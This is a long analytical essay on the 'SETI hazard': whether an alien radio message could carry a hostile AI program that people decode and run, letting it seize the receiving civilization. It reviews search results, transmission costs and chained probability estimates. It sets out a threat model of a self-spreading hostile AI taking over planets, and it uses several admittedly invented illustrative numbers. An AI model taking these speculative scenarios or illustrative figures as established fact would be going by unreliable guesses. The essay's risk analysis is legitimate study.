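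In his later paper, Turchin concedes that near-light travel would make an attack by message useless, but he calls the objection too general because it would make all of SETI useless as well. However, a skeptic can accept the objection and still see a use for SETI, because a civilization that stayed at home could transmit for millions of years, and we could hear it without ever meeting its ships. The objection applies to civilizations that want to expand, and those are the most likely attackers.

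Turchin describes two situations in which a message would still make sense. In one, AI never gets far beyond human ability, nobody can travel between the stars, and many civilizations in our galaxy try to influence one another by radio. In the other, AI is powerful, ships travel at 10 to 50 percent of the speed of light, and civilizations are about 100 million light-years apart. The first situation undermines the later steps of the attack, because a weaker AI would be less dangerous to the people who received it. The second requires a superintelligence that has had millions of years to improve its ships and still cannot beat the speed that Armstrong and Sandberg expect from fission. That is possible, since intelligence cannot remove a physical limit such as dust, but it makes the attack depend on a narrow set of conditions.

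### Reaching a civilization at the right time

A victim must have radio telescopes and computers, but no AI powerful enough to recognize the trap. Humanity entered this vulnerable period around 1960, when the first searches started. Turchin expected it to end with self-improving AI, perhaps around 2030 and perhaps as late as 2100. The period may therefore last about a century, on a planet nearly five billion years old. A single message arriving at a random time in the planet's history would have about one chance in 50 million of arriving during that century.

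The sender therefore has to transmit continuously. In Turchin's example, the attackers live in the Andromeda galaxy, which he places 2 million light-years away, and their ships travel at half the speed of light. He writes that the signal would arrive 1 million years before the ships, but the gap would be 2 million years, because the signal takes 2 million years and the ships take 4 million. Correcting this doubles his estimate of the chance that Earth's vulnerable period falls within the gap, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500.

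An attacker in Andromeda would not care which planet in our galaxy acted on its message. But it could expect at least one listener during the 2 million years only if a new technological civilization appeared in the Milky Way about that often. At that rate, some 2,500 would have appeared over the past five billion years. None of them has taken over the galaxy, so nearly all must have died out or stayed quiet. Turchin accepts this consequence, and thinks the attack is possible only in a universe where most civilizations fail and a few, perhaps one in a thousand, succeed.

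Slower ships give the signal a longer lead, so the sender could expect listeners even if civilizations were rarer. If ships travel at 1 percent of the speed of light, a signal from Andromeda would arrive 198 million years before them. If a new civilization appeared in our galaxy only once every 500 million years, the sender could expect 0.4 listeners in that time, and the galaxy would have had only about ten earlier civilizations.

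Turchin concludes that the attack also requires AI to be moderately difficult to build. If AI is easy to build, young civilizations soon have their own and are vulnerable only briefly. If it is very hard, more of them die out from other causes before they can become senders, and a small, stable seed AI is less likely to exist.

### The cost of the transmission

In Centauri Dreams' dialogue, Cooper considers it a huge gamble to transmit for centuries, or even millions of years, when the senders may not know that anyone else exists. He is mainly questioning hopes of a friendly message. Animals help their kin because they share genes, and help strangers who may return the favor, but aliens are not our kin and would wait centuries or millennia for us to return a favor. He allows for exceptional motives, such as spreading a religion or leaving a last message before extinction. His argument is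 weaker against hostile senders, who would at least expect to gain something.

Interstellar transmission is demanding for hostile and friendly senders alike. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, estimate that a serious attempt to reach anyone would have to continue for at least hundreds or thousands of years. *Interstellar communication. IV. Benchmarking information carriers* (2017) finds that microwave beacons that shine in all directions are the most energy-efficient direct transmitters, but still very costly over large distances. An attacker needs more than a beacon because it has to deliver a program, which a pure tone cannot carry. Haqq-Misra and his coauthors calculate that a telescope with a square kilometer of collecting area could detect the Arecibo radar from 200,000 light-years away when it sends a pure tone, but from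 only about 5 light-years when it spreads the same power over a wide band.

Hippke and Learned answer the cost objection in one sentence, saying that a malicious message is cheaper than battleships. They give no calculation, but the figures in Carrigan and in Armstrong and Sandberg are enough to make one.

Sending a message to a single nearby star takes far less energy than sending a probe. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes at half the speed of light takes about 10^21 joules, if the launcher wastes half its energy. The same energy would run Carrigan's 1,000-kilowatt transmitter for about 30 million years.

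Over the distance to Andromeda the comparison reverses. Andromeda is 40,000 times as far away as the 50 light-years that Carrigan assumed, so each beam must be 1.6 billion times as powerful to deliver the same number of bits. If the sender accepts 100 bits a second instead of 100,000, the beam needs 1.6 × 10^12 watts. A dish the size of Arecibo's would illuminate a patch of the Milky Way about 200 light-years across, and covering the whole galaxy would take about 250,000 such patches:

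250,000 × 1.6 × 10^12 watts = 4 × 10^17 watts

This is about a billionth of the Sun's output, so a civilization with collectors around its star could supply it. But self-copying probes would take far less energy. Armstrong and Sandberg allow two fission probes per galaxy, in case one fails, and the transmitter would use as much energy as launching both in about 80 minutes. Even if the self-copying machine weighed 500 tons, their upper limit, instead of 30 grams, the launch energy would run the transmitter for only about 2,600 years, compared with the signal's lead of 2 million years in Turchin's example. Larger telescopes at the receiving end would help, but a larger dish in Andromeda would not help much, because a narrower beam covers less of the galaxy.

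Turchin suggests leaving some of the work to the victims, who would have to build whatever they needed to read the faint message beside the beacon. He also argues that his galaxy-wide picture of dimmed stars would take little effort, because the sender would have to launch only a single self-copying probe. Even the slowest probes would finish in about 10 million years. But this method, the easiest he proposes, requires probes that the sender could already send to other galaxies, which would make the message unnecessary.

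Probes have other advantages. *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes* (2022) cites a calculation by Rose and Wright that storing information in matter and shipping it to another star can take less energy than transmitting it. A probe in our solar system could also study human languages and record internet traffic that leaks into space, so it might learn details of human computers that a distant virus writer lacks. This would make unaided infection more plausible, but only for an attacker that already had a probe here.

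A message's main advantage over a probe is that it arrives earlier. That could decide a race between two civilizations for the same galaxies, and Turchin expects the one that attacks by message to win. For a civilization without a rival, arriving earlier is a weak reason to spend more energy on a method that works on fewer planets.

### Failure and exposure

A sender has reason to expect an attack to fail, because the receivers may never decode the message or may refuse to run the program. Turchin replies that a fraudster does not expect to fool everyone and is content to rob one person in a hundred. An attacker who wants a few outposts in another galaxy can likewise tolerate many failures, since each outpost can build ships and take the rest of the galaxy.

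The comparison works only if potential victims are plentiful. A fraudster with a success rate of 1 percent needs about 100 targets for each expected victim. In the Andromeda example, 100 new civilizations would have to appear in the Milky Way during the 2 million years before the ships arrive, or one every 20,000 years. At that rate, 250,000 civilizations would have appeared over five billion years, and all of them must have left the galaxy unoccupied. The sender could aim at 100 galaxies instead, but would then have to transmit 100 times as much.

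A failed attack also leaves a target that knows where it came from. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to relations between civilizations. He concludes that rational decision-makers should avoid unprovoked attacks because they could hardly be sure of success, and that interstellar wars would probably be rare. A broadcast seems especially risky because the sender cannot control who else hears it, and the listeners may include older civilizations that recognize the program and can retaliate.

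Deterrence is weaker, however, when ships are slow and the attacker is far away, which are the same conditions that favor a message. A punitive fleet traveling at half the speed of light would take 4 million years to reach an attacker 2 million light-years away. In Turchin's scenario, captured planets also retransmit the program, so a receiver might trace the signal only to an earlier victim. The scarcity of victims is therefore a stronger objection than the fear of revenge.

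### Whether hostile messages would outnumber the rest

Turchin's most ambitious argument is that we should expect a hostile message even if almost every civilization is harmless. A planet captured by a hostile program would devote itself to spreading that program, as a living thing devotes much of its energy to reproduction. Humanity spends less than a million dollars on sending messages to aliens, about one part in a hundred million of its resources. If a captured civilization spends about a tenth of its resources, it would send as many signals as ten million healthy civilizations, and a listener would be as likely to hear from it as from all of them combined.

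The first version of the argument put the ratio at only one million, because Turchin used the budget for SETI. That money pays for listening, so the later comparison is the better one. If I is the number of captured civilizations and H the number of healthy ones, the hostile share of all signals is:

10^7 × I ÷ (10^7 × I + H)

The formula gives one half for one captured civilization and ten million healthy ones, but zero if there are no captured civilizations, however large the ratio is. The argument therefore depends on at least one attack having already succeeded, which means that a sender chose to attack by message, found a civilization in its vulnerable period, and sent it a program that worked. Skeptics doubt these steps, and the ratio is not evidence for any of them.

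Turchin could reply that the original attacker would also transmit heavily, before it had captured anyone. But a missionary or a dying civilization might do the same, and the formula assumes that every healthy civilization is as uninterested in transmitting as ours. Suppose there are one captured civilization, ten million others that behave like us, and nine friendly ones that transmit as eagerly as the captured one. Adding those nine lowers the hostile share from one half to 9 percent.

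Selection also favors messages that get copied, whether or not they do harm. Turchin imagines one containing a warning about a dangerous physics experiment and a request to pass the warning on. He expects harmful messages to outcompete harmless ones eventually, because a program that dismantles a whole solar system can build a stronger transmitter than one that leaves the inhabitants alone. This is plausible after many rounds of copying, but an attack has to succeed in the first rounds before selection can improve it.

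An attack by message keeps spreading only if each captured civilization captures more than one other on average. With a success rate of 1 percent, each would need more than 100 vulnerable civilizations within its reach. Otherwise the attack dies out, as a disease does when its hosts rarely meet. Turchin considers a universe with civilizations 100 million light-years apart, where the first attack began five billion years ago, leaving time for about 50 rounds of copying. He expects that to produce many strong signals from different sources, and acknowledges that astronomers observe no such signals.

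## How likely a detection with readable content is

Astronomers have looked for signals from other civilizations since 1960 and have confirmed none. Skeptics find this reassuring. They think a detection is unlikely, and they expect a first one to reveal only that a transmitter exists, with nothing to decode or run. Both forecasts are reasonable, but they depend on the kind of sender assumed, and a hostile sender differs from the average one in ways that affect them.

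### Where the searches stand

The largest search program, Breakthrough Listen, began in 2015 with $100 million pledged over ten years. *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) credits it with exploring far more of the possible signals than all the searches of the previous fifty years combined. Most of its growth now comes from equipment that searches while a telescope does other work. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes such a system at MeerKAT, an array of 64 dishes in South Africa. It has made about 1.2 million usable pointings since mid-2022 and adds about 29,000 new stars a month. At that rate, it would need about ninety years to cover the 32 million stars on its target list.

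Astronomers describe what a null result rules out by stating the minimum power a transmitter would need for the search to detect it. They use the equivalent isotropic power, which is the power a transmitter would need to produce the same signal strength if it radiated equally in all directions. The Arecibo radar had a transmitter of about one megawatt and an antenna that concentrated the beam some 20 million times, so its equivalent power was about 2 × 10^13 watts.

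*Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) counts about 6.2 million stars that happened to lie in the telescope's beam during an early Breakthrough Listen survey, using a model of the galaxy to include those too faint for catalogs. Since the survey found no signal, at most one star system in 100,000 within about 8,000 light-years has a nearly continuous narrowband transmitter with 2,500 times Arecibo's equivalent power. If the same limit held throughout the Milky Way, which has roughly 200 billion stars, it would still allow two million such transmitters. *The FAST-SETI Milky Way Globular Cluster Survey I* (2025) found no signal among several hundred thousand stars in five globular clusters, which are dense groups of old stars.

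These searches looked for narrow signals, which carry little information. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) looked for any excess radio emission between 2 and 4 gigahertz, whatever its form. The data came from a general sky survey by the Very Large Array in New Mexico between 2017 and 2026, and the stars all lie within 326 light-years. In the survey's first catalog, 51 stars coincided closely with a radio source. Fifty of these are natural emitters, such as flaring stars, and the remaining source is not at the star's position. Later observations added detections but no convincing candidate. Among stars that are not known radio emitters, fewer than one in 43,000 has a steady transmitter with an equivalent power above about 2 × 10^19 watts.

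Because it accepts every kind of signal, Croft's survey has poor sensitivity. For it to detect a signal from a star 50 parsecs (163 light-years) away, the transmitter would need about 46,000 times as much power as Breakthrough Listen requires for a pure tone. The survey could detect Earth's combined radio leakage from no more than a quarter of a light-year away.

These searches would miss a message like Carrigan's. Suppose his 1,000-kilowatt transmitter, 50 light-years away, uses an antenna like Arecibo's. A pure tone from it would be about 30 times stronger than Breakthrough Listen needs, but sending 100,000 bits a second would spread the signal over something like 100,000 hertz. Software that looks for tones a few hertz wide would ignore that signal, and it would be about 1,500 times too weak for Croft's survey. The null results are therefore stronger evidence against beacons than against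 messages. They are evidence against an attacker sending messages only if the attacker would also provide a beacon, as Turchin expects.

### How much of the search space is covered

*How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) estimated that large radio surveys up to 2018 had covered about 6 × 10^-18 of the "haystack" to be searched. This haystack has eight dimensions: three for position in space, and one each for sensitivity, frequency, signal width, repetition rate and polarization. If it were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 liters, the contents of a large hot tub. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) cites a lower estimate, made in 2010 by Jill Tarter and colleagues, of 5 × 10^-26 to 1.5 × 10^-18, depending on whether a transmitter lasts 100 years or 3 billion.

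Such fractions don't give the probability that a search would have found somebody, though people often cite them to show that the silence means nothing. The haystack gives empty space the same weight as the space around stars, and its size depends on boundaries that its designers chose. It extends to 10,000 parsecs, and its volume grows with the fifth power of that distance, so halving the distance would shrink it by a factor of 32. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) criticizes the measure as hard to interpret and heavily weighted toward high frequencies. *SETI in the Spatio-Temporal Survey Domain* (2019) calculates that optical surveys cover 10 to 100 times as much of the haystack as typical radio programs, although the two look for different things.

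The haystack also leaves out modulation, the variation that carries information and the property that matters most for a dangerous message. Wright and colleagues treat it as too difficult to measure and count only signals of constant strength.

What silence says about a particular kind of sender depends on how likely the searches were to find it. If p is the probability that such a sender is there, and c the probability that astronomers would have noticed it by now, then the probability after an unsuccessful search is:

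p(1 − c) ÷ (1 − pc)

If p is 10 percent and astronomers had a 90 percent chance of noticing the sender, silence reduces the probability to about 1.1 percent. If they had only a 0.1 percent chance, it stays at almost 10 percent. A sender who doesn't care whether anyone hears fits the second case, while an attacker who needs victims should be closer to the first.

### Whether anyone is there to send

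Some skeptics doubt that there are any senders to find. The usual starting point is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate at which stars form by a series of factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. Using a best guess for each factor often gives a large number, so the lack of detected signals seems to need explaining.

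Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, researchers at Oxford, found a mistake in this reasoning in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). Using a single best guess for each factor ignores how uncertain it is, and the uncertainties compound when the factors are multiplied. In their artificial example, each of nine factors is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.2. The average of each factor is 0.1, so the product of the averages is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain 100 civilizations. But when the factors are drawn at random many times, about 21 percent of the simulated galaxies are empty. A few very small factors are enough to empty a galaxy, while a minority of crowded galaxies keeps the average at 100.

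"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" replaces the best guesses in the Drake equation with ranges that reflect current knowledge. The range for the origin of life is enormous, since nobody knows how rare it is. After accounting for astronomers' failure to detect other civilizations, the paper puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy between 53 and 99.6 percent, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe between 39 and 85 percent.

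This explains the silence well, but it reduces the hazard less than one might expect. The figures for the observable universe leave a 15 to 61 percent chance that somebody else exists, so on their own they divide the risk by less than seven. The figures for the galaxy leave a 0.4 to 47 percent chance, and they matter more if attackers have to be nearby, as they do if large transmitters are impractical. Turchin expects attacks from other galaxies, so the figures for the observable universe are the relevant ones for his argument.

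The economist Robin Hanson and three coauthors present a more specific model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). It starts from the observation that humanity seems to have appeared early. If intelligent life requires n very unlikely steps in succession, the chance of completing them grows roughly as the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilizations should appear far in the future.

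Hanson and his coauthors explain this by arguing that civilizations have a limited time in which to appear. Expansionist civilizations, which they call loud or "grabby", spread through space, change what they occupy, and prevent new civilizations from arising there, so any new civilization must appear before the space fills up. They fit the model to Earth's history and to the fact that we see no such civilizations, and estimate that grabby civilizations already occupy 40 to 50 percent of the universe and could reach us in 200 million to 2 billion years. They infer that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because slower expansion would give us time to see them coming.

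This model contains many potential attackers, but most are harmless to listeners on Earth for now because their light has not arrived. Radio messages travel no faster than light, so when a civilization's messages reach us, we can also see its region of space as it was when it sent them. Only a civilization that had barely begun to expand by then could be heard without also being easy to see. Civilizations that stay at home would be no easier to find. The model requires that fewer than about one in 10,000 of them ever become expansionist for even one other to have been active in our galaxy at any time.

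The reassurance depends on occupied space looking different from empty space. Hanson and his coauthors concede that the changes may be too subtle for us to have noticed. If so, the civilizations could expand more slowly than we would infer from the empty sky, and several might already be within radio range.

### Eager senders

We can infer more from silence about a sender who wants attention. Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, considers what a civilization within 650 light-years would do if it tried its best to reach its neighbors. It would use large space telescopes to examine the 200,000 or so old, Sun-like stars in that volume and pick out the planets with life, oceans and continents. Zuckerman guesses that about 600 would qualify, including Earth. The civilization could then aim one antenna permanently at each. A solar collector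 200 meters on a side would supply the 60 megawatts that each antenna needs, although the antenna might have to be an array 1,000 kilometers across. The signal at Earth would be about ten billion times stronger than the best searches need to detect it.

Zuckerman argues that ordinary sky surveys would have recorded such a sender's signal even without SETI, and estimates from its absence that the Milky Way contains at most about 100,000 civilizations trying this hard. The calculation is loose, because even if there were 100,000, there would be a 37 percent chance that none was within 650 light-years, where we should expect one on average. A conventional 95 percent limit would be 300,000. Zuckerman also considers a firm limit premature, because surveys have yet to cover most of the radio spectrum and have covered even less of the infrared.

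Croft also found that astronomers could have recorded a beacon like Zuckerman's and thrown it away. A transmitter that spread the same power over many channels between 2 and 4 gigahertz would have been obvious at every star measured. But Zuckerman's signal is only a few hertz wide, and in one of the survey's channels it would be so strong that the software would almost certainly have deleted it as interference from Earth. Zuckerman's example also transmits at 10 gigahertz, outside the survey's range.

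Participants in online discussions of existential risk have extended the argument to distant and much richer senders, whose beacons could outshine ordinary astronomical objects. If a sender converted a billion Suns' worth of matter, about 2 percent of the stars in a galaxy like ours, entirely into radiation over ten billion years, the beacon would be about fifty times as bright as the Milky Way. Astronomers routinely find quasars, the brilliant centers of certain galaxies, more than ten billion light-years away, and an unnatural color would distinguish a beacon from them. Nuclear fusion releases only about 0.7 percent of the energy in matter, so a beacon powered by fusing the same supply would be a third as bright as the Milky Way. It would be much less conspicuous, but the sender could concentrate the power in a few radio frequencies.

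The surveys are incomplete, dust in our own galaxy hides part of the sky, and a strange object can sit in a catalog for years before anyone examines it. Still, the argument works well against the attackers Turchin has in mind. They would need engineering on this scale to send a program between galaxies, so if they exist and want to reach everyone, it is odd that nobody has noticed them.

The reply is that an attacker might prefer a signal that only a civilization with computers would notice. Karl Jansky first identified radio waves from space in the early 1930s, before electronic computers existed. If astronomers of that time had found a message containing a program, people would have had decades to study it and become suspicious before they could run it. A message found now could be on the internet within days.

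The attacker has an independent reason to do this, so the idea does more than save the hypothesis. It also suggests that the signal would be hard to find without digital processing but easy with it, for example a transmission spread over many frequencies in a pattern that a computer can recognize. However, whether a telescope can pick up a faint signal depends mostly on the telescope's size and its distance from the transmitter, and the sender knows neither. A signal that is just faint enough for one planet would be too faint for another and obvious to a third. The sender would lose victims by hiding the signal, and could delay the dangerous step more simply by sending a program that needs a powerful computer.

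The reply also applies to only part of the original risk. If one attacker in ten would hide from people without computers, silence is still evidence against the existence of the other nine. Humanity has now had both computers and radio telescopes for more than sixty years, so continued searching without a detection gradually becomes evidence against the tenth as well.

Silence may also mean that civilizations are common but that powerful beacons take too many resources to run for long, as *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) suggests. If so, anything we detect would more likely be something nobody meant us to receive.

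### What signal averaging removes

Shostak replied to Carrigan that SETI receivers would lose any message while finding the signal. In SC Media's *ET could hack internet*, he compares signal averaging to "a microbe filter" that screens out alien viruses.

Averaging helps because noise fluctuates randomly and partly cancels, while a steady signal adds up. But averaging also blurs anything that changes quickly. Suppose a transmitter sends ten binary digits a second by switching a tone on for 1 and off for 0. A receiver that averages over one second records only how many of the ten were 1s. If five were 1s, 252 different sequences would give the same reading. Averaging over five minutes would reduce 3,000 digits to one number.

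Shostak's description fits most of the data that astronomers have kept, but no longer all of it. At the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia, Breakthrough Listen's equipment could record the original measurements of the incoming wave at about 86 terabytes an hour. MacMahon and Czech explain that the team usually deleted these measurements after producing averaged spectra, because storing them all was too expensive. At the Parkes telescope in Australia, the later equipment wrote only the reduced data unless somebody asked for more. When the MeerKAT system finds a candidate, however, it saves a "stamp", a small piece of the original data around the signal, so that astronomers can analyze it again. The stamp would preserve any message within it that was strong enough to read, but it would not include a message at some other frequency.

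The original data don't help if the signal is too faint. MeerKAT observes each target for 290 seconds with a resolution of about 1 hertz, roughly equivalent to averaging 290 one-second measurements. This reduces the noise by a factor of √290, or about 17. A signal that is ten times the noise after averaging is therefore only 0.6 times the noise in any single second, which is too weak for anyone to read one digit a second from it. Without the averaging, the signal itself would be lost in the noise. Cooper gives the Wow! signal, a strong burst that an Ohio telescope recorded in 1977, as a possible example. If it came from a distant transmitter, the telescope might have picked up its energy but not its modulation.

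Larger telescopes can remove this protection. FAST, the Chinese telescope that observed the globular clusters, has roughly eight times MeerKAT's collecting area. It would raise the signal to between four and five times the noise in each second, which is enough to begin reading one digit a second with some errors. Reading a hundred digits a second would need a hundred times FAST's area, more than any existing telescope has. A signal that a survey barely detects might remain unreadable for decades, even with every large telescope pointed at it. But a confirmed detection would be a strong reason to build larger telescopes, and a message from a stronger transmitter would not require them.

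Averaging therefore does little to reduce the risk from a sender who wants us to read the message, because astronomers would almost certainly go back to the source with better equipment. It does prevent a program from entering a computer unnoticed during the search, but that was already close to impossible.

### Content that appears after the announcement

Astronomers can announce a detection without finding any content. *The Search for Technosignatures* points out that they need only evidence of an intelligent source, not a deciphered message. Garrett expects them to recognize any content gradually, as they work through the stages of decoding. A narrow tone might also accompany a weaker, wider-band signal that only deeper observations would reveal.

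This order of events weakens the skeptics' second reassurance. To confirm a detection, other observatories need to know where to point and which frequency to listen to. After a public announcement, anyone with suitable equipment can record the signal. Garrett concludes that in most realistic cases the data, or the means of obtaining them, will be widely available before anyone understands what they contain. By the time a government learned that a message contained a program, it would be too late to restrict access.

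A signal can become public before researchers have identified its source. Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1, or blc1, was a narrow, slowly drifting signal that researchers found in archived Parkes observations of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It was the first to pass all the program's interference filters. The press reported it in December 2020, ten months before the team published its results. The team had found similar signals in observations of other parts of the sky, which showed that blc1 came from human technology.

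Nobody found a message in the blc1 signal, and it caused no harm. If it had been a real alien signal, however, every large observatory would have known where to look long before the team finished its analysis.

### Risk today and risk after a detection

Skeptics are probably right that the first confirmed signal will contain nothing readable. Most searches are for narrowband signals, and a signal is easier to detect than to decode. But an attacker's signal has to be readable to work, so the average signal is a poor guide to what an attacker would send.

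Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 1,000 possible first detections, 900 are beacons or leakage and 100 contain something readable. Suppose also that 10 of the 1,000 come from attackers, all of whom send readable messages. Before anyone examines the signal, the chance that it is hostile is 1 percent. If it turns out to be a bare beacon, the chance falls to zero, at least until somebody finds a second component. If it turns out to be readable, the chance rises to 10 percent. The rarity of readable signals therefore gives us no more protection from attack than the rarity of attackers already does, and it makes a readable signal more suspicious.

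The improbability of any detection has a similar limit. The risk from a readable message, as we see it today, is:

P(harm) = P(readable message) × P(harm given a readable message)

If, again only for illustration, the first probability is one in 10,000 over the next century and the second is one in 1,000, the risk today is one in ten million. When a readable message arrives, the first probability becomes 1 and the risk rises ten thousandfold, to one in 1,000, although nobody has learned anything new about what alien programs do. The low prior probability was a good reason not to worry beforehand, but the people who hold the message cannot use it to decide whether to run the message. Today's small risk therefore does not determine what rules they should follow.

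Detecting a message would refute the argument that we may be alone, but it could make the argument from visible engineering more useful, since astronomers would then have a particular place to examine. If the message came from a nearby star with no sign of large-scale construction around it, the sender would be less likely to belong to an expansionist civilization. The source could still be such a civilization's relay, or a planet it had captured and only started to build on.

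## Whether the objections together make the risk negligible

No single objection rules out deliberate execution, so a skeptic who calls the risk negligible has to combine several. Guesses at the resulting risk range from 1 percent to 10^-2008, mostly because they measure different things.

### Four estimates

| Who made it | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leech | 10^-2008 | Success of one attempt at unaided infection, by a sender who picks bytes at random |
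| A commenter in an online discussion of existential risk | Trillionths of a percent, or about 10^-14 | Plausibility of the hazard, granting that expansionist aliens live in our neighborhood |
| The essay that started the discussion | 0.1 to 0.2 percent | Human extinction caused directly by SETI within 1,000 years |
| Turchin, in an early draft | About 1 percent | Extinction through an alien message, with no period given |

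Leech's figure is for a single attempt, but repetition hardly matters. The 5 × 10^18 attempts that a link could have delivered since the Big Bang would raise it only to about 5 × 10^-1990. The figure's limitation is that it doesn't cover a program that people decode and run.

The essay estimates the risk by multiplying two guesses. Its author thinks there is a 99 percent chance that at least one good argument makes the risk minimal. The main candidates are that expansionist civilizations travel at nearly the speed of light and that we would see them. If all these arguments fail, the author puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. With a 1 percent chance that they all fail, the overall risk is 0.1 to 0.2 percent, a result the author considers far from robust.

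Turchin's 1 percent estimate is a judgment with no calculation behind it. He lists five conditions for an attack to cause extinction, rates two of them as highly likely, and says that nobody can put numbers on them. He ends the same draft by remarking that SETI carries no risk at all if Earth is the only inhabited planet, which he takes to be the mainstream view. In his later paper, he drops the figure and says that the risk may be regarded as minor. Hippke and Learned give no figure either. Despite their paper's title, they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large.

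Leech considers an extinction-class asteroid far more worrying than an alien virus, while Turchin rates the risk from alien messages above the risk from asteroids. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large impact, or one in ten million per century. Leech's figure is far below that, and Turchin's is 100,000 times above it. The two views are compatible because Turchin also thinks direct infection is implausible.

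### The chain of six conditions

The commenter listed six conditions for the attack to succeed and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were met. Each condition has one estimate for a message sent to nobody in particular and another for a message written to exploit humanity. The commenter admitted that these estimates were little more than gut feelings. The last column below replaces them with equally invented numbers for deliberate execution, purely as an illustration.

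| Condition | Untargeted message | Targeted message | Illustration: deliberate execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content makes sense to its recipient | 0 | 1% | 50% |
| The code suits the recipient's computers | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| The program arrives intact | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
| Enough computing power is available | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| A working AI fits into the transmission | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| Human caution does not stop it | 1% | 10% | 50% |

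For a targeted message, the commenter's numbers give:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 = 10^-8

This is a million times higher than a trillionth of a percent. The commenter could reach that figure by adding that the chance of anybody targeting humanity in this way is only one in a million. That may well be true, but it is a claim about senders, and the chain has no factor for it.

The first two conditions assume that the message must infect computers without human help. The commenter asks whether aliens could write strings of bytes that compile and run on human machines, but people who have decoded a program can write an emulator for it. The third number is also too low if people run the code deliberately. The commenter based it on worries about the telescope's location, its settings and the weather, but a sender can deal with most of these through repetition and error-correcting codes.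 The sixth condition relies on the commenter keeping a suspicious message off the internet and switching off the telescope, but other people could record the same signal. Another participant in the discussion put the chance that somebody would try to run published alien code at close to 1.

The illustrative column treats decoding as an even bet and hardware as a minor nuisance. It is stricter than the commenter about program size, which remains a serious obstacle. The product is:

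0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0011

That is about one in 900, or about 100,000 times the commenter's result. It is also very sensitive to the inputs, since dividing each of the six numbers by three would reduce it to 1.5 in a million. Both products assume that a hostile message has arrived and that the program does its damage once it runs. If the chance of such a message arriving in the next century were one in 100,000, the risk for the century would be about one in 100 million. The risk would then be low mainly because hostile messages are rare, and that rarity would not protect people who had already received one.

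### How a chain can make the risk look too small

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50 percent chance, which multiplied to about 2 percent. After Trump got through the first four, Silver's method put his chance at 25 percent, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent. He won the nomination. Yudkowsky uses this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who break an event into stages tend to forget that success at one stage changes the odds at the next. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 100 percent. Avoiding high probabilities can greatly lower the result, since ten stages at 80 percent each multiply to 11 percent, while ten at 98 percent multiply to 82 percent.

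The first mistake can make a probability look far too small. Suppose the jelly beans in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, with each equally likely. The chance of drawing a hundred blue ones in a row is one in three, but somebody who treats the draws as independent will raise one-third to the hundredth power and get about 2 × 10^-48.

Alien senders probably resemble the jar to some extent, because a sender able to solve one problem can probably solve others. Imagine that an attack involves five tasks. One sender in a hundred is very competent and has a 90 percent chance at each task, while the rest have a 10 percent chance. The average chance of success at a task is then 10.8 percent, and multiplying the averages gives:

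0.108^5 ≈ 0.000015, or one in 68,000

The correct calculation keeps the two kinds of sender apart:

0.01 × 0.9^5 + 0.99 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0059, or one in 170

The naive estimate is too low by a factor of 400, because almost all successful attacks come from the small minority of senders who are competent. Each early success makes it more likely that the sender is one of them. After two successes, that probability has risen from 1 percent to 45 percent.

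Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. Jeff Kaufman made this point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky criticized his step-by-step estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, would work. Kaufman's numbers were conditional, and he pointed out that businesses get decent predictions from the same method when they estimate how many people will complete each step toward a purchase. He conceded that it is hard to imagine having really seen the early steps succeed, and that this makes such predictions less reliable.

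The commenter's numbers are also conditional, but the commenter still counts one difficulty twice in the first two. A sender who can write code that compiles on human computers must know a great deal about their architecture and programming languages. If the first condition is met, the second should therefore be close to certain.

Dependence between the conditions can also help the skeptic. A short program probably needs a lot of computing power to learn, and a trained one is long, so it is harder for a program to be both short and light on computing power. Turchin admits a similar conflict in his draft, whose premises require senders close enough to transmit a large program but too far away to travel here. He calls the requirement "very contradictory" and guesses that the most likely attackers are between 100,000 and 1 billion light-years away.

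The chain's three zeros are a more serious mistake. They make the product zero whatever the other factors are, and no later evidence can raise it. Zero is a harmless approximation for unaided infection by a sender who has never heard of us, but it is wrong for deliberate execution. The zeros also hide other ways a message could do harm. Turchin imagines one that promises a new source of energy from rapidly compressed plutonium but causes a planetary disaster. He considers such messages less common than self-copying ones, because a destroyed civilization cannot pass them on. Adding routes need not make the total probability large, since ten routes with a probability of one in a billion each add up to only one in 100 million.

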